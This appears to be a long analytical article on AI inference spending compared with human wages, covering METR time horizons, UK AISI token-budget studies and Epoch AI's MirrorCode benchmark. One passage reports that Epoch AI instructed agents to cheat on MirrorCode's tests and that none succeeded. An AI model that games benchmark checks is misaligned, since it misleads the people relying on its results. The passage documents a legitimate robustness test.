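### Larger tasks and a larger share of the wage

Redwood Research replied that much of the rise in spending is harmless, because longer tasks also cost more when humans do them. It recommended tracking the cost ratio, which is the agent's cost divided by the human wages for the same job. An agent that costs $6 on a job worth $120 in wages has a ratio of 5%. So does an agent that costs $24 on a job worth $480, although it costs four times as much.

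Redwood Research's argument starts from a chart of task length against budget. The human line is straight by definition, because the time horizon is measured in human hours and a task that takes twice as long costs twice as much in wages. Redwood Research expects an AI's curve to start parallel to the human line, at a lower cost, and then flatten. Better models would move the curve somewhat to the left, making the same work cheaper, and extend its straight part to longer tasks.

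If the horizontal axis shows the share of human cost instead of dollars, the straight part of the curve becomes vertical. A better model can reach longer tasks at the same share, which moves the curve up. Redwood Research uses "inference scaling" to mean a gain that comes from moving right along the axis, by spending a larger share of the human cost. The hypothetical models below improve by the same amount in each way.

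| Model | Longest task at 50% success | Human cost | AI spending | Cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 1 hour | $120 | $6 | 5% |
| New model that moves the curve up | 4 hours | $480 | $24 | 5% |
| New model that needs a larger share | 4 hours | $480 | $240 | 50% |

The two new models would appear to make equal progress on METR's headline graph. But developers could repeat the improvement in the second row many times without the AI becoming more expensive than the human. If they repeated the improvement in the third row, the next model would cost five times as much as the human.

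Redwood Research suspects that most progress in 2025 was of the kind in the second row, although it thinks the gold-medal results at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad depended partly on spending a larger share. Its charts illustrate what it expects using invented data, which it labels as fake, so they don't test this suspicion.

The reply also doesn't refute Ord's reasoning as directly as it may seem to. Ord had already divided each cost by the length of the task, and dividing his hourly cost by the human wage gives the cost ratio. If his hourly costs are rising while wages stay the same, the ratio is rising too. The distinction between larger tasks and a larger share of the human cost does answer people who point only to growing bills, but the dispute with Ord depends on whether his figures are right.

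The human line is also straight only if every hour of human work costs the same. In his interview with Rein, Daniel Filan pointed out that people who know how might take a couple of minutes to multiply two-digit numbers by hand, and just as long to solve a simple differential equation. METR would give both tasks the same length. But if the person multiplying earns $20 an hour and the person solving the equation earns $100, two minutes of their work cost 67 cents and $3.33. The same AI spending would then be five times larger relative to the cost of human work on the multiplication task.

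### Why the chart can overstate costs

To make its chart, METR gave each run one large budget instead of running the agents separately at each budget. It counted a run as a failure at every cost below the amount the run had spent when it finished. An agent cut off early may still be preparing and have nothing to submit, even if it could have finished on a smaller budget if it had known the limit from the start.

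The best result at each cost is therefore at least as good as the chart shows, and the true hourly costs are the same or lower. This could also explain why the early parts of the curves are steeper than Redwood Research expects. Ord found that horizons grew faster than spending before the sweet spot, and late answers would produce that pattern. If newer models tend to wait longer before answering, the method makes them look more expensive than older ones for reasons unrelated to how much spending the work requires.

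Measuring task difficulty by human completion time may contribute to the steep rise in hourly cost. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to estimate how difficulty for AI rises with human time. Difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. A little extra spending could therefore move an agent's horizon quickly through the 2-to-30-minute range. Beyond that, the same increase in spending would extend the horizon less, and the hourly cost would start to climb.

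Dividing a spending limit by a horizon can also overstate the hourly cost. Suppose an agent spends $2 on each two-hour task it solves and $60 on an eight-hour task. METR fits its curve to all the tasks together, so the success on the eight-hour task might raise the agent's horizon from 1.5 hours to two. The higher horizon appears on the chart only when the limit reaches $60, and dividing $60 by two hours gives an hourly cost of $30. But the agent spent $1 an hour on the two-hour tasks and $7.50 an hour on the eight-hour task.

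The $60 limit is the right number for someone who must set one limit for every task and wants the full horizon. But someone forecasting whether an AI can do a particular two-hour job needs to know the cost of that job. Redwood Research avoids the problem by counting only the spending on tasks of the length in question.

### What the run data show

METR has since published data on individual runs, including token counts for most of them. Multiplying those counts by market prices gives much lower costs than Ord's. GPT-5's successful runs on tasks of one to two hours had a median cost of $1.29, but its calculated horizon reached that range only when the spending limit exceeded $10. For recent leading models, successful runs on tasks close to the 50% horizon typically cost about 3% of the human price, with no upward trend from older models to newer ones.

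A spending limit also makes little difference to the pace of progress in these data. An agent's affordable horizon is the longest task length at which it has at least a 50% chance of both succeeding and staying below a set share of the human cost. With a limit of one thirty-second of the human cost, or about $9 for a two-hour task, this horizon has doubled roughly every three months since 2024, about the same rate as with no limit.

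These results support Redwood Research's guess about 2025 more than Ord's conclusion, but they have limitations. The token counts don't separate input from output, so the prices are approximate. METR used different scaffolds for different models, which affects how many tokens they need. Agents may also succeed mainly on the cheaper tasks of each length, so the median cost of a success is weak evidence of what the failed tasks would cost. The 3% ratio also depends on which human the AI is compared with. If the human is an insider who knows the code and needs a tenth of an outsider's time, the AI's 3% becomes 30%.

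The 3% figure is also specific to the kind of work METR tests. METR's January note reports that horizons for visual computer use, such as clicking through a program's menus, were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software tasks. If an agent spent as much on a task at that shorter horizon as on a software task at the longer one, its cost ratio would be 120% to 300%. It would probably spend less on the shorter task, but the 3% can't be assumed to hold for office work.

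A better test would use separate runs at several budgets. METR could give successive models the same tasks and scaffold, tell them in advance that they may spend 1%, 10% or 100% of the human cost, and record what they spend on both failures and successes. Redwood Research would be right if newer models did better at 1% and 10%, and Ord would be right if they improved mainly at 100%. A reader of Redwood Research's reply suggested comparing how fast inference costs and horizons double. That would be cheaper, but Ord couldn't use METR's total costs because they include money spent past the plateau.

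The full experiment would involve six runs on each of the 31 longest tasks. If every run cost as much as eight hours of human work at $143.61 an hour, the total could reach about $214,000 per model. Some of those tasks take people longer than eight hours, which would raise the total.

The low ratio raises the opposite question to Ord's, which is how much longer the horizons would be with more spending. If METR's horizons come from spending about 3% of the human cost, matching that cost would mean spending around 33 times as much. The gain depends on how much the horizon still grows with extra spending. At Ord's saturation point, where the horizon grows as the tenth root of spending, 33 times the budget would make it 1.4 times as long. Redwood Research thinks returns could be better on work that is easy to check, with the horizon perhaps doubling for every eightfold increase in spending, which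 would make it 3.2 times as long. If horizons double every four months, the extra budget would be equivalent to between two and seven months of progress.

METR published a larger update on 20 November 2026. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review, METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. One task asked AI models to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. A cost ratio can't be calculated for such a task, because no run succeeded. For tasks that software can check automatically, the UK AI Security Institute has measured directly how horizons change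 when models may use more tokens.

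## The UK AI Security Institute's tests with larger token budgets

METR lets each model use tokens until its results level off, then publishes one time horizon. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured how results change as the token budget grows. McFadyen and colleagues tested 12 models released between April 2025 and April 2026 on seven benchmarks, with limits of 5 million to 100 million tokens per run. They ran only two of the models on all seven. They ran six on the five main benchmarks, ten on a set of 71 short security exercises, and five on The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network.

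Each model had five runs at every task. On the main benchmarks, it had five more runs at each task under a second condition. In the first condition, the scaffold only confirmed that it had saved each answer. In the second, the scaffold reported whether the answer was correct (or, on HealthBench, how many points it had earned), and the model could try again. Runs on the security benchmarks always included this feedback.

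### Gains beyond the usual budget

McFadyen and colleagues looked up the budgets that other testers normally use and compared scores at those budgets with scores at their own, higher limits. TerminalBench consists of tasks done by typing commands into a computer, and SWE-Bench Pro consists of changes to real software projects. For these two benchmarks, they measured gains from the top of the usual budget range.

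| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Limit in the study | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| TerminalBench | 0.9 to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 0.5 to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

On the first two benchmarks, the spread in gains between models was nearly as large as the average gain. On the security exercises, about 8% of tasks needed between 10 million and 50 million tokens.

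The small gain on TerminalBench depends on where the comparison starts. Its public leaderboard limits time instead of tokens, and the 7.3 million figure corresponds to the longest limit for any task, 3.3 hours, while the median limit is 15 minutes. AISI's July 2026 post *More compute, more capability* starts from 1 million tokens and reports that going to 10 million raised performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%. Someone estimating performance at 10 million tokens from scores at 1 million would have been badly wrong, but scores at 7 million would have given almost the right answer.

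McFadyen and colleagues also checked whether scores were still rising at the limit. They counted growth as weak if it was below one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens. By that standard, all six models were still improving on TerminalBench and all ten on the security exercises, but none on HealthBench. FrontierMath, Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-Bench Pro gave mixed results. However, the standard is low enough that a model gaining two points per tenfold increase counts as still improving, and few forecasts would depend on two points.

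A curve can also flatten for opposite reasons. On The Last Ones, Claude Sonnet 4.5 levelled off because it could get no further, while Claude Mythos Preview did so after completing most of the steps.

Many models also stopped before using up their budgets. The scaffold ended a run if a model submitted essentially the same answer three times in a row. Without feedback, at least 92% of runs ended this way on every main benchmark except TerminalBench, where about a third ran out of tokens. On HealthBench, no run without feedback came near the 10-million-token limit. The study therefore shows that these models did not use the extra tokens available on HealthBench in this scaffold, but it does not show whether they would in another.

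Fresh starts did help on HealthBench. When McFadyen and colleagues split the same total token budget between ten runs and counted only the best, the share of conversations with a good score rose from 50% to 78%. Part of that rise may come from grading errors by GPT-4o-mini, a small model. In a sample of its scores, 17% were more than 0.2 too high, on a scale where a perfect answer earns 1. About as many were too low, so McFadyen and colleagues argue that the errors cancel. That is true of an average, but not when only the best of ten runs counts. If the errors were independent, 84% of sets of ten would include at least one such overestimate. But the errors tended to cluster on the same conversations, which makes the problem smaller.

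### Why the ability to check matters

McFadyen and colleagues suggest that extra tokens help most when a model can use them to search, test and revise. A model that writes a program can run it, read the error message and fix the fault. In a security exercise, the model can see whether an attempt worked. On HealthBench, a model writes medical advice and nothing in the task shows whether the advice is good, so the second million tokens add little to what the first few thousand provided.

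*Interaction Scaling* (2026) tested this more directly by giving one model, Claude Sonnet 4, the same 15 hard programming tasks under several strategies. With 1,000 tokens, the model solved 80% of the tasks by generating several solutions and keeping the best, and 58% by revising one solution after feedback. With 5,000 tokens, it solved 78% by keeping the best solution and 93% by revising. With 20,000, it solved at least 98% by revising. When it reasoned without any feedback, it solved 73% with 5,000 tokens and at most 87% in any set-up. The test was small, but every strategy used the same tasks and model, so differences in subject matter can't explain the result.

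HealthBench lacks the feedback that the other benchmarks give, but it also differs from them in other ways. McFadyen and colleagues acknowledge that its questions may depend mainly on what a model already knows, or that the grader may not recognise better answers. Larger token budgets don't always help in security work either. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that the effect of budgets varied widely on Cybench, a set of offensive security exercises. On a defensive benchmark, Claude Opus 4.8 got the highest score with about a tenth of the tokens that DeepSeek's models used.

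The choice of model can matter more than the token budget, even when agents can check their work. In *AnalogLayoutWorld* (2026), agents lay out electronic circuits and verify the designs. GPT-6 Astra scored 0.75 with an average of 11.2 million tokens per task, while GLM-5.3 scored 0.48 with 34.5 million. Most of the agents still seemed able to benefit from more tokens.

### Feedback as part of the budget

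Telling a model whether its answer is correct may help it in ways that spending more on tokens can't. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions raised the success rate by 25 percentage points when the scaffold revealed whether each answer was correct, and by 9 points when it didn't. On SWE-Bench Pro, the gains were 16 points with feedback and 13 without. On TerminalBench, feedback made no clear difference to which tasks models eventually solved, but models made 90% of their gain within 5 submissions with feedback, compared with 14 without it.

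Even the runs without feedback benefited from the answer key, because each run was scored on its best submission. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last submission, scores fell on most benchmarks, but not on SWE-Bench Pro, where models that reached a correct answer tended to keep it.

On Humanity's Last Exam, models needed about 13 submissions to get most of the benefit of being told whether their answers were correct. Outside a benchmark, someone has to check those answers. If each check costs $25 of an expert's time, 13 checks add $325 to the cost of the tokens. An expert who can check the answers might also be able to answer the question, in which case the client would have little need for the AI.

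A forecast should therefore specify whether the AI learns that an answer is wrong and may try again. "An AI will answer this question correctly within $100" could mean that its first answer must be right, or that one of 13 answers must be. AI Digest's ban on unfair advantages would let the AI learn that its program crashed, but not use an answer key. Getting some kinds of feedback is also riskier outside the test. AISI's simulated networks have no defenders, but a failed attempt on a real network might raise an alarm.

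### How the limit changes a time horizon

AISI calculates time horizons for its security exercises in much the same way as METR does for software, but usually reports the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. It normally allows only 2.5 million tokens per task. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, explains that with this limit, models still fail often enough for AISI to calculate a horizon, and results from different years remain comparable. AISI acknowledges that results under this limit understate what models can do.

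In July AISI also published horizons for larger budgets. Raising the limit 20-fold, from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, lengthened the leading models' 80% horizon about sevenfold, from about 2 hours to about 14. One recent model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes to 4 hours. The leading models' gain was much larger than earlier guesses about software tasks implied. Redwood Research's guess for easily checked work, a doubling for every eightfold increase in spending, would make the horizon 2.7 times as long. At Ord's saturation point, the same 20-fold increase would make it only 1.35 times as long.

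The 14-hour estimate is less certain than the change. The longest exercise takes a human 12 hours, so a 14-hour horizon is longer than any task AISI tested. Only six exercises take eight hours or more, and AISI has few human timings for those. AISI reported in May that Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt within 2.5 million tokens. A higher limit couldn't improve those results, so any increase in that model's horizon must come from shorter tasks it had failed and from how the fitted curve extends past the data. AISI also wrote in May that without the 2.5 million token limit, models succeed too often for it to calculate horizons.

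The token limit affects the trend as well as the level. In February AISI estimated that the horizon at 2.5 million tokens was doubling every 4.7 months. For models released in the year before its July post, the trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. If the horizon at the lower limit were still doubling every 4.7 months, the horizon at the higher limit would be doubling every 2.9 months. Extrapolated for another year, the horizon would grow 6-fold at the lower limit, from 2 hours to 12, and 17-fold at the higher limit, from 14 hours to about 240, or six working weeks. An extrapolation so far beyond a 12-hour suite is not reliable, but it shows how quickly two forecasts can diverge even when the forecasters agree about every model.

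Newer models seem to gain more from a higher token limit mainly because they can solve harder tasks and solve them more consistently. McFadyen and colleagues counted a task as within a model's reach if at least two runs solved it. Newer models had more tasks within reach on the security exercises and all five main benchmarks. They didn't always need fewer tokens for the tasks they could solve, and they showed no clear reduction on FrontierMath or Humanity's Last Exam. A low limit therefore understates what newer models can do more than it does for older ones, which makes progress look slower than it is.

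This pattern holds on average, but not on every task. AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the benchmark.

### Longer tasks need more tokens

A fixed limit also cuts off the longest tasks first. AISI took 211 of METR's software tasks and 78 of its own security exercises, found the fewest tokens that any agent had used to solve each one, and compared this with how long the task takes a skilled human. The relationship was roughly:

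fewest tokens = k × (human time)ᵃ

Here k is a constant, and a is between about 0.7 and 1.0. A task that takes a human ten times as long therefore needs about 5 to 10 times as many tokens (10^0.7 to 10^1.0).

The human's pay also grows tenfold, so the cost ratio stays the same if the tokens grow tenfold and halves if they grow fivefold. The human-cost-equivalent budget, which is based on wages, therefore keeps up with longer tasks, unlike a fixed limit of 2.5 million tokens. The finding is also evidence against the idea that longer tasks must take a rising share of the human wage, although it concerns the cheapest success on each task and provides little evidence about the cost of an ordinary run.

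The estimate of *a* uses only successful runs, which could bias it in either direction. A task that needs 200 million tokens can't appear in the data if every run stopped at 50 million, so the longest tasks in the sample are those that needed unusually few tokens for their length. This makes *a* too low. But agents solve short tasks more often, and the lowest token count among 50 successes is likely to be lower than the lowest among two, even if typical runs use the same number of tokens. This makes short tasks appear to need fewer tokens relative to long ones, which makes *a* too high.

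*Think Fast* (2026) found a steeper relationship using a different measure. It estimated the length of tasks that models can do without writing out their reasoning, and compared this with the number of reasoning tokens such tasks require. Tasks that take humans ten times as long required about 15 times as many tokens. If that held for agents' work, the cost ratio would rise by half with every tenfold increase in task length.

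Human time is also a poor guide to how many tokens an agent will use on any single task. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) compared agents' token use on 500 software bugs with experts' estimates of how long each would take to fix. Agents used more tokens on about 7% of the bugs rated at under 15 minutes than on the average bug rated at over an hour, and they used fewer on about 11% of the bugs rated at over an hour than on the average bug rated at under 15 minutes.

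The number of tokens needed per hour of human work varies just as much in AISI's own examples. No model completed The Last Ones, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, with a budget below 30 million tokens, or 1.5 million per human hour. But Mythos Preview completed exercises of 8 to 12 human hours within 2.5 million tokens, or at most about 0.3 million per hour.

AISI's rule of thumb is that a one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions and a week-long task billions. This is steeper than the relationship AISI reports. With an exponent a of 1.0, a 40-hour working week should take 40 times as many tokens as an hour. If an hour takes 2 million tokens, a week would take 80 million. Forecasters who budget for long jobs should decide which of the two estimates they believe, because the difference is more than tenfold.

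### What the tokens cost compared with wages

AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a March 2026 post written with the security company Irregular, reports that runs with a 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average and less than $60 at most. Irregular's runs of up to 1,000 steps cost from under $1 to nearly $100. At AISI's upper bound of $60 for 50 million tokens, a million tokens costs $1.20 and 2.5 million cost about $3. The price is probably low because agents often re-read the same text, for which providers charge less.

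If a security expert earns $100 an hour, the two limits cost these shares of the human's pay:

| Human time | Human cost | 2.5 million tokens ($3) | 50 million tokens ($60) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | $17 | 18% | 360% |
| 1 hour | $100 | 3% | 60% |
| 2 hours | $200 | 1.5% | 30% |
| 12 hours | $1,200 | 0.25% | 5% |

For a 12-hour task, the cost of hiring a human would buy a billion tokens. That is 400 times the lower limit of 2.5 million tokens and 20 times the higher limit of 50 million, so even the higher limit costs no more than 5% of what the human would.

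Cotra's claim, as stated earlier, is that the required budget b* seldom lies between a tenth of the human cost and ten times it. AISI's results for long tasks are not evidence against this. If a 12-hour task becomes possible somewhere between $3 and $60, readers who imagine any budget in that range, here $120 to $12,000, all agree that AI can do it. The results do count against testers who stop at $3 and conclude that AI can't do the task, and against forecasters who treat such a test as a measure of what AI can do at any reasonable price.

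The cost comparison is less clear for shorter tasks. Using all 50 million tokens costs 30% of the human's pay for a two-hour task, and more than the human's pay for tasks under 36 minutes. But most runs cost much less than the maximum, and a $10 run costs 5% of the human's pay for a two-hour task.

Three things could bring b* closer to the human cost. One is that the prices are old, because AISI and Irregular tested models released up to November 2025, while the 14-hour horizon depends on models from 2026. If the newer models cost five times as much per token, a full run would cost up to $300, or a quarter of a person's pay for 12 hours' work.

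A forecast's b* also depends on how reliably it requires the AI to succeed. McFadyen and colleagues list a cost of about $80 for a run of 100 million tokens on The Last Ones, compared with $2,000 for 20 hours of an expert's time. In AISI's tests, Mythos Preview completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. If those are their true success rates and attempts are independent, a 90% chance of at least one success takes three attempts with Mythos Preview and seven with GPT-5.5. Those attempts would cost $240 and $560, or 12% and 28% of the human cost. With Mythos Preview, a forecast that requires success half the time could have a b* of $80, which is outside the disputed range, but requiring 90% would put b* inside it.

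The third is that success rates may keep rising beyond the budgets anyone has tested. AISI found that each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the average success rate. In its example, a model might go from 5% at 2 million tokens to 30% at 50 million, or about 5.4 points per doubling. If the 50 million tokens cost $60 and the trend continued on tasks that cost $1,200 in wages, the model would complete 35% of them with a budget of $120 per task, 53% with $1,200 and 71% with $12,000. Whether a forecast that AI will complete half of these tasks is correct would then depend on the budget.

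Some evidence suggests that the trend bends first. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) tracked agents' performance on four benchmarks from 100,000 to 100 million tokens and compared it with repeated independent tries. With independent tries, whoever has ten times as many gets the best result 10 times out of 11, whether that means ten tries against one or 100 against 10. The agents kept improving, but at the largest budgets they gained less from ten times the tokens than they would have from ten times as many independent tries.

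Stopping a run and starting again can therefore lower the average cost of a success. AISI and Irregular found that this cost first fell as the budget grew, then rose. A very low limit wastes money by stopping runs that were about to succeed, and a very high one spends too much on runs that have already gone wrong. If every run in the example above uses its full allowance, one success takes an average of 40 million tokens with runs of 2 million (2 million divided by 5%) and 167 million with runs of 50 million. Restarting is better if every task has a 5% chance of being solved in a 2-million-token run. It doesn't help with tasks that need more than 2 million tokens, and some of AISI's tasks took more than 10 million.

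### A curve or a single point

McFadyen and colleagues recommend that testers report success over a range of budgets instead of a single score. Noam Brown made a similar argument in *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, a talk at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. He said that single scores hide trends in both capability and safety, and proposed plotting performance against computation. He also wants AI companies to update the frameworks they use to decide whether a model is dangerous, so that these account for people who spend realistically large amounts.

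McFadyen and colleagues collected 61 published sources that describe tests on their seven benchmarks, of which 42 did not report a token limit and 57 did not report a cost limit. A forecaster predicting next year's score on such a benchmark therefore usually can't find out what budget produced the current score.

A curve lets each reader look up the result for the budget they have in mind, so readers don't have to agree on a budget. In the example above, a reader who would pay $120 per task finds 35%, and one who would pay $1,200 finds 53%. But a forecast that something will or won't happen by a certain date needs a single answer, so someone still has to choose a point on the curve.

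The right budget to use depends on what the forecast is for. McFadyen and colleagues note that results at high budgets show what a well-funded group could achieve, while results at low budgets show what becomes available to people with little money. A government worried about attacks on its networks needs both, and neither budget is limited by what a security expert would earn. An employer who wants to know whether AI can take over a job needs results at a budget equal to the cost of having a person do the work.

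Spending as much on tokens as a human would be paid for the six longest exercises, which average 10 hours each, would cost up to $30,000 per model for five runs of each exercise. The same runs would cost at most $1,800 with a limit of 50 million tokens. AISI is trying to define a "minimum informative budget", beyond which a model stops solving new tasks, and to predict results at high budgets from cheaper runs.

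Such predictions have a mathematical limit when the extra budget is used for repeated tries. *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (2026) shows that a fixed number of runs per task can't determine the success rate for a larger number of tries, however many tasks are tested, unless testers add an assumption about how difficulty varies between tasks. For example, if a system solves a task on 1% of its tries, there is a 95% chance that five runs will all fail, which is the same result it would get on a task it can never solve. With 100 tries, it would have a 63% chance of solving the first task and no chance of solving the second.

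## MirrorCode and budgets for weeks of human work

The Last Ones, the longest task in AISI's tests, would take an expert about 20 hours. Some programming projects take a person months, and testing whether AI can do them costs more than a few dollars. In June 2026 Epoch AI and METR released MirrorCode, a benchmark in which an AI has to rebuild 25 existing programs without seeing their source code. The programs range from small command-line utilities to cryptography tools, interpreters (programs that run other programs) and software for biologists.

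Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* says many software benchmarks limit spending to $1 to $10 per task, even when the work would take a human weeks. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt one of MirrorCode's 25 programs, a bioinformatics toolkit called gotree with more than 40 commands and about 16,000 lines of code, in 14 hours for $251. At that rate of spending, a $10 limit would have ended the run after about 33 minutes. The benchmark would have recorded a failure, which a forecaster could have taken as evidence that AI can't do projects of this size.

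### How the benchmark works

The AI gets the program's documentation and some example tests. It can run the original program on any input and see the output, but it can't access the internet or the original code. Each program has hundreds or thousands of tests, and the AI's version must print exactly the same text as the original in every one. According to Epoch AI's results page, an average of 34% of the tests are hidden, so a program that only stores the answers to the visible tests will fail. Scoring runs on a separate system without the original program, so a wrapper around the original would not work. When Epoch AI told agents to cheat in a trial, none of them succeeded.

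AISI found that extra tokens help most when a model can test its work and revise it, and MirrorCode lets a model do both. The model can run the visible tests any number of times without ending its attempt. It can also create new inputs, run both programs on them and compare the results. A human engineer hired for the same job could do all of this too, so it doesn't give the model an unfair advantage.

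In the original study, each attempt at a Small or Medium program had a budget of 1 billion tokens. Large programs had a separate budget, and there was no time limit. Epoch AI's leaderboard for newer models allows 10 billion tokens per attempt but stops each attempt after seven days. AISI's upper figure for its own runs is $1.20 per million tokens. At that price, 1 billion tokens cost $1,200 and 10 billion cost $12,000. At the $120 hourly wage on METR's chart, $12,000 would pay an engineer for 100 hours.

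### Results by program size

The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days on a single MirrorCode* reports overall scores of 56% for Claude Opus 4.7, 44% for GPT-5.5 and 32% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Every model reliably rebuilt small programs such as uuid, but none rebuilt any of the large ones. Failed attempts typically still passed at least 90% of the tests.

The leaderboard leaves out the ten Small programs, so its scores can't be compared with these. If Opus 4.7 solved all ten and every program counts equally, the Small programs account for 40 points of its 56%, and the other 15 programs account for 16. Its score on those 15 alone would be 27%. A forecast that "the best MirrorCode score will pass 50%" could therefore be true or false for the same model at the same budget, depending on whether the Small programs are included.

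The study also tested older models. Leading models from a year earlier would have scored about 30% and managed only simpler programs such as a calendar utility, according to the researchers, quoted in Import AI (2026), a newsletter by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. Over that year, the cost of running the same tasks tripled from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 and fell by two-thirds from Opus 4.1 to Opus 4.7. If both older models solved about 30% of the tasks, OpenAI's cost per solved task roughly doubled and Anthropic's fell by a factor of 5.6. Anthropic's decrease is within Epoch AI's estimate that the cost of a given capability drops 5- to 10-fold a year, but a forecaster who had followed only OpenAI's models would have seen costs rise.

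### One program solved and one not

Besides gotree, Epoch AI describes a single run on one of the largest tasks. The run cost $2,600 and lasted 19 days without human help. Epoch AI doesn't name the program or give the result in its summary, but the run presumably failed, since no model solved a large program.

Epoch AI believes an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks for gotree and months for the most complex programs. The table assumes the engineer would need three months for the 19-day task, working 40 hours a week at $120 an hour.

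| | gotree | The 19-day run |
|---|---|---|
| Human working time | 80 to 680 hours | 520 hours |
| Human cost | $9,600 to $81,600 | $62,400 |
| AI spending | $251 | $2,600 |
| Cost ratio | 0.3% to 2.6% | 4.2% |
| AI running time | 14 hours | 19 days (456 hours) |
| Result | 2,000 of 2,001 tests passed | Presumably failed |

The estimate of human time for gotree covers a very wide range, but this hardly affects the conclusion. Even if the job takes only two weeks, the AI would cost less than a tenth as much as the engineer unless the engineer earned $31 an hour or less. Failed attempts matter more, because Opus 4.7's average cost would reach a tenth of the lowest estimate of the human cost if it needed nearly four runs for each success.

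MirrorCode counts a program as solved only if it passes every test, so gotree is strictly unsolved, although Epoch AI considers the result near-perfect. The best versions failed one of the 2,001 tests, an unusual case in a command for editing date annotations. The budget needed to rebuild gotree therefore depends on the standard for success. Producing a version that biologists could use probably takes at most a few hundred dollars, but $251 wasn't enough to pass every test, and it isn't known how much would be.

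A client might pay an engineer to fix the fault. If that took a day, it would cost $960, almost four times as much as the AI's work, but the total would still be at most 13% of the cost of having a human do the whole job. However, the repaired version wouldn't count toward a forecast that AI will do the whole job by itself.

A reader of Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), the newsletter that announced the benchmark, argued that the tasks are easier than they look because the programs are mostly collections of standard functions, which an AI can write one at a time. The costs fit this description, since $251 for gotree's 40 commands is about $6 per command, which is within the usual limit for a single task on other benchmarks. If the reader is right, gotree is a better test of whether an AI can keep doing short tasks correctly for 14 hours than of whether it can handle one long, tangled problem.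 Getting every short task right is still difficult, because if each command had an independent 95% chance of being right, all 40 would be right only 13% of the time.

### Whether the failures ran out of money

A budget of 4% of the human cost could be raised many times over and still be below that cost. Whether more spending would have produced a working program depends on how the failed runs ended.

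An attempt with a pass rate of 90% could have fallen short for any of three reasons. The AI may have used up its tokens while it was still fixing faults, in which case a larger budget could have helped. It may have stopped with visible tests still failing because it had run out of useful ideas, and a larger budget would then have made little difference. Or it may have passed every visible test and submitted its program, unaware that it would fail some hidden ones. It might have found those faults by comparing its program with the original on more inputs, but only if it had known to keep looking.

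The pass rate can also make a program seem closer to completion than it is. Suppose the 19-day run had passed 900 of 1,000 tests. The table shows how much spending it would take to bring the expected number of failures below one, depending on how quickly failures decline as spending grows.

| Effect of each doubling in spending | Doublings needed | Required budget | Share of human cost |
|---|---|---|---|
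| Removes three quarters of the failures | 4 | $41,600 | 67% |
| Removes half of the failures | 7 | $332,800 | 533% |
| Removes none | No number is enough | Infinite | Infinite |

In the first two rows, the required budget is within a factor of ten of the human cost, which Cotra expects to be rare. If the budget were equal to the human cost, $62,400, a forecast that AI can rebuild the program would be right in the first row and wrong in the second. In the third row, arguments about the budget would not matter.

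Testers could tell these cases apart by recording how many tests each run was still failing at $650, $1,300 and $2,600. If that number was still falling quickly at the end, a more expensive run would be worth paying for, and the result that "no model solved any large program" would reflect the budget as much as the models. If the number hadn't changed since $650, the money would be better spent on a different model.

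### Elapsed time as a second limit

A larger budget can't always shorten a run that lasts 19 days. At its average of $137 a day, the run would have cost only about $960 within the leaderboard's seven-day limit. At $1.20 per million tokens, that is 0.8 billion tokens, or 8% of the 10 billion allowed. Even at gotree's faster pace, seven days would use only about 2.5 billion. Runs like these would reach the time limit well before the token limit, so doubling the token allowance would not help them.

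The same thing can happen with a budget based on human pay. A single run at $137 a day could cost about $12,500 over the three months the engineer would need, a fifth of the engineer's wages. It would have to continue for 304 days to cost $41,600, the amount in the first row of the table above. If it finished the job then, a forecast that AI can do the job for no more than a human would be paid would be correct, but not a forecast that AI can do it as cheaply and as quickly as a human.

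The reverse happens when the AI makes many attempts at once. Thirty parallel runs of 19 days each would cost $78,000, which is more than the engineer would cost, but they would finish more than two months earlier. If each run had a 10% chance of success, at least one would succeed with 96% probability. Someone who urgently needed the program might pay the difference. This only works if separate attempts are useful, because when each step depends on the one before, the second agent has to wait for the first.

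Human and AI time also need a common definition. The AI's 456 hours of running time are nearly as many as the human's 520 working hours, but the AI works nights and weekends, so it finishes almost five times sooner by the calendar. Calendar time is better for most forecasts because it measures how long a client waits. By that measure, the AI is at least 24 times as fast as the engineer on gotree.

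Long runs also complicate forecast deadlines. A 19-day attempt has to begin by 12 December to finish by the end of the year. If a company releases a model on 20 December that could do the job, a forecast about what AI "can do" by 31 December comes true, but a forecast about what AI "has done" by then does not. For a task that takes three minutes, the two forecasts would almost always have the same outcome.

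### Remembered source code

MirrorCode's target programs are mostly open-source, so the models were probably trained on their code. A model that can recall how gotree works needs less trial and error than an engineer who has never seen it. The cost ratio of 0.3% to 2.6% could then be far too low for a new program of the same size.

The researchers screened the programs for signs that models had memorised them. Models rebuilt several programs that showed no such signs and failed to rebuild some that did. Epoch AI concludes that memorisation doesn't explain most of the results, but can't rule out that it contributed.

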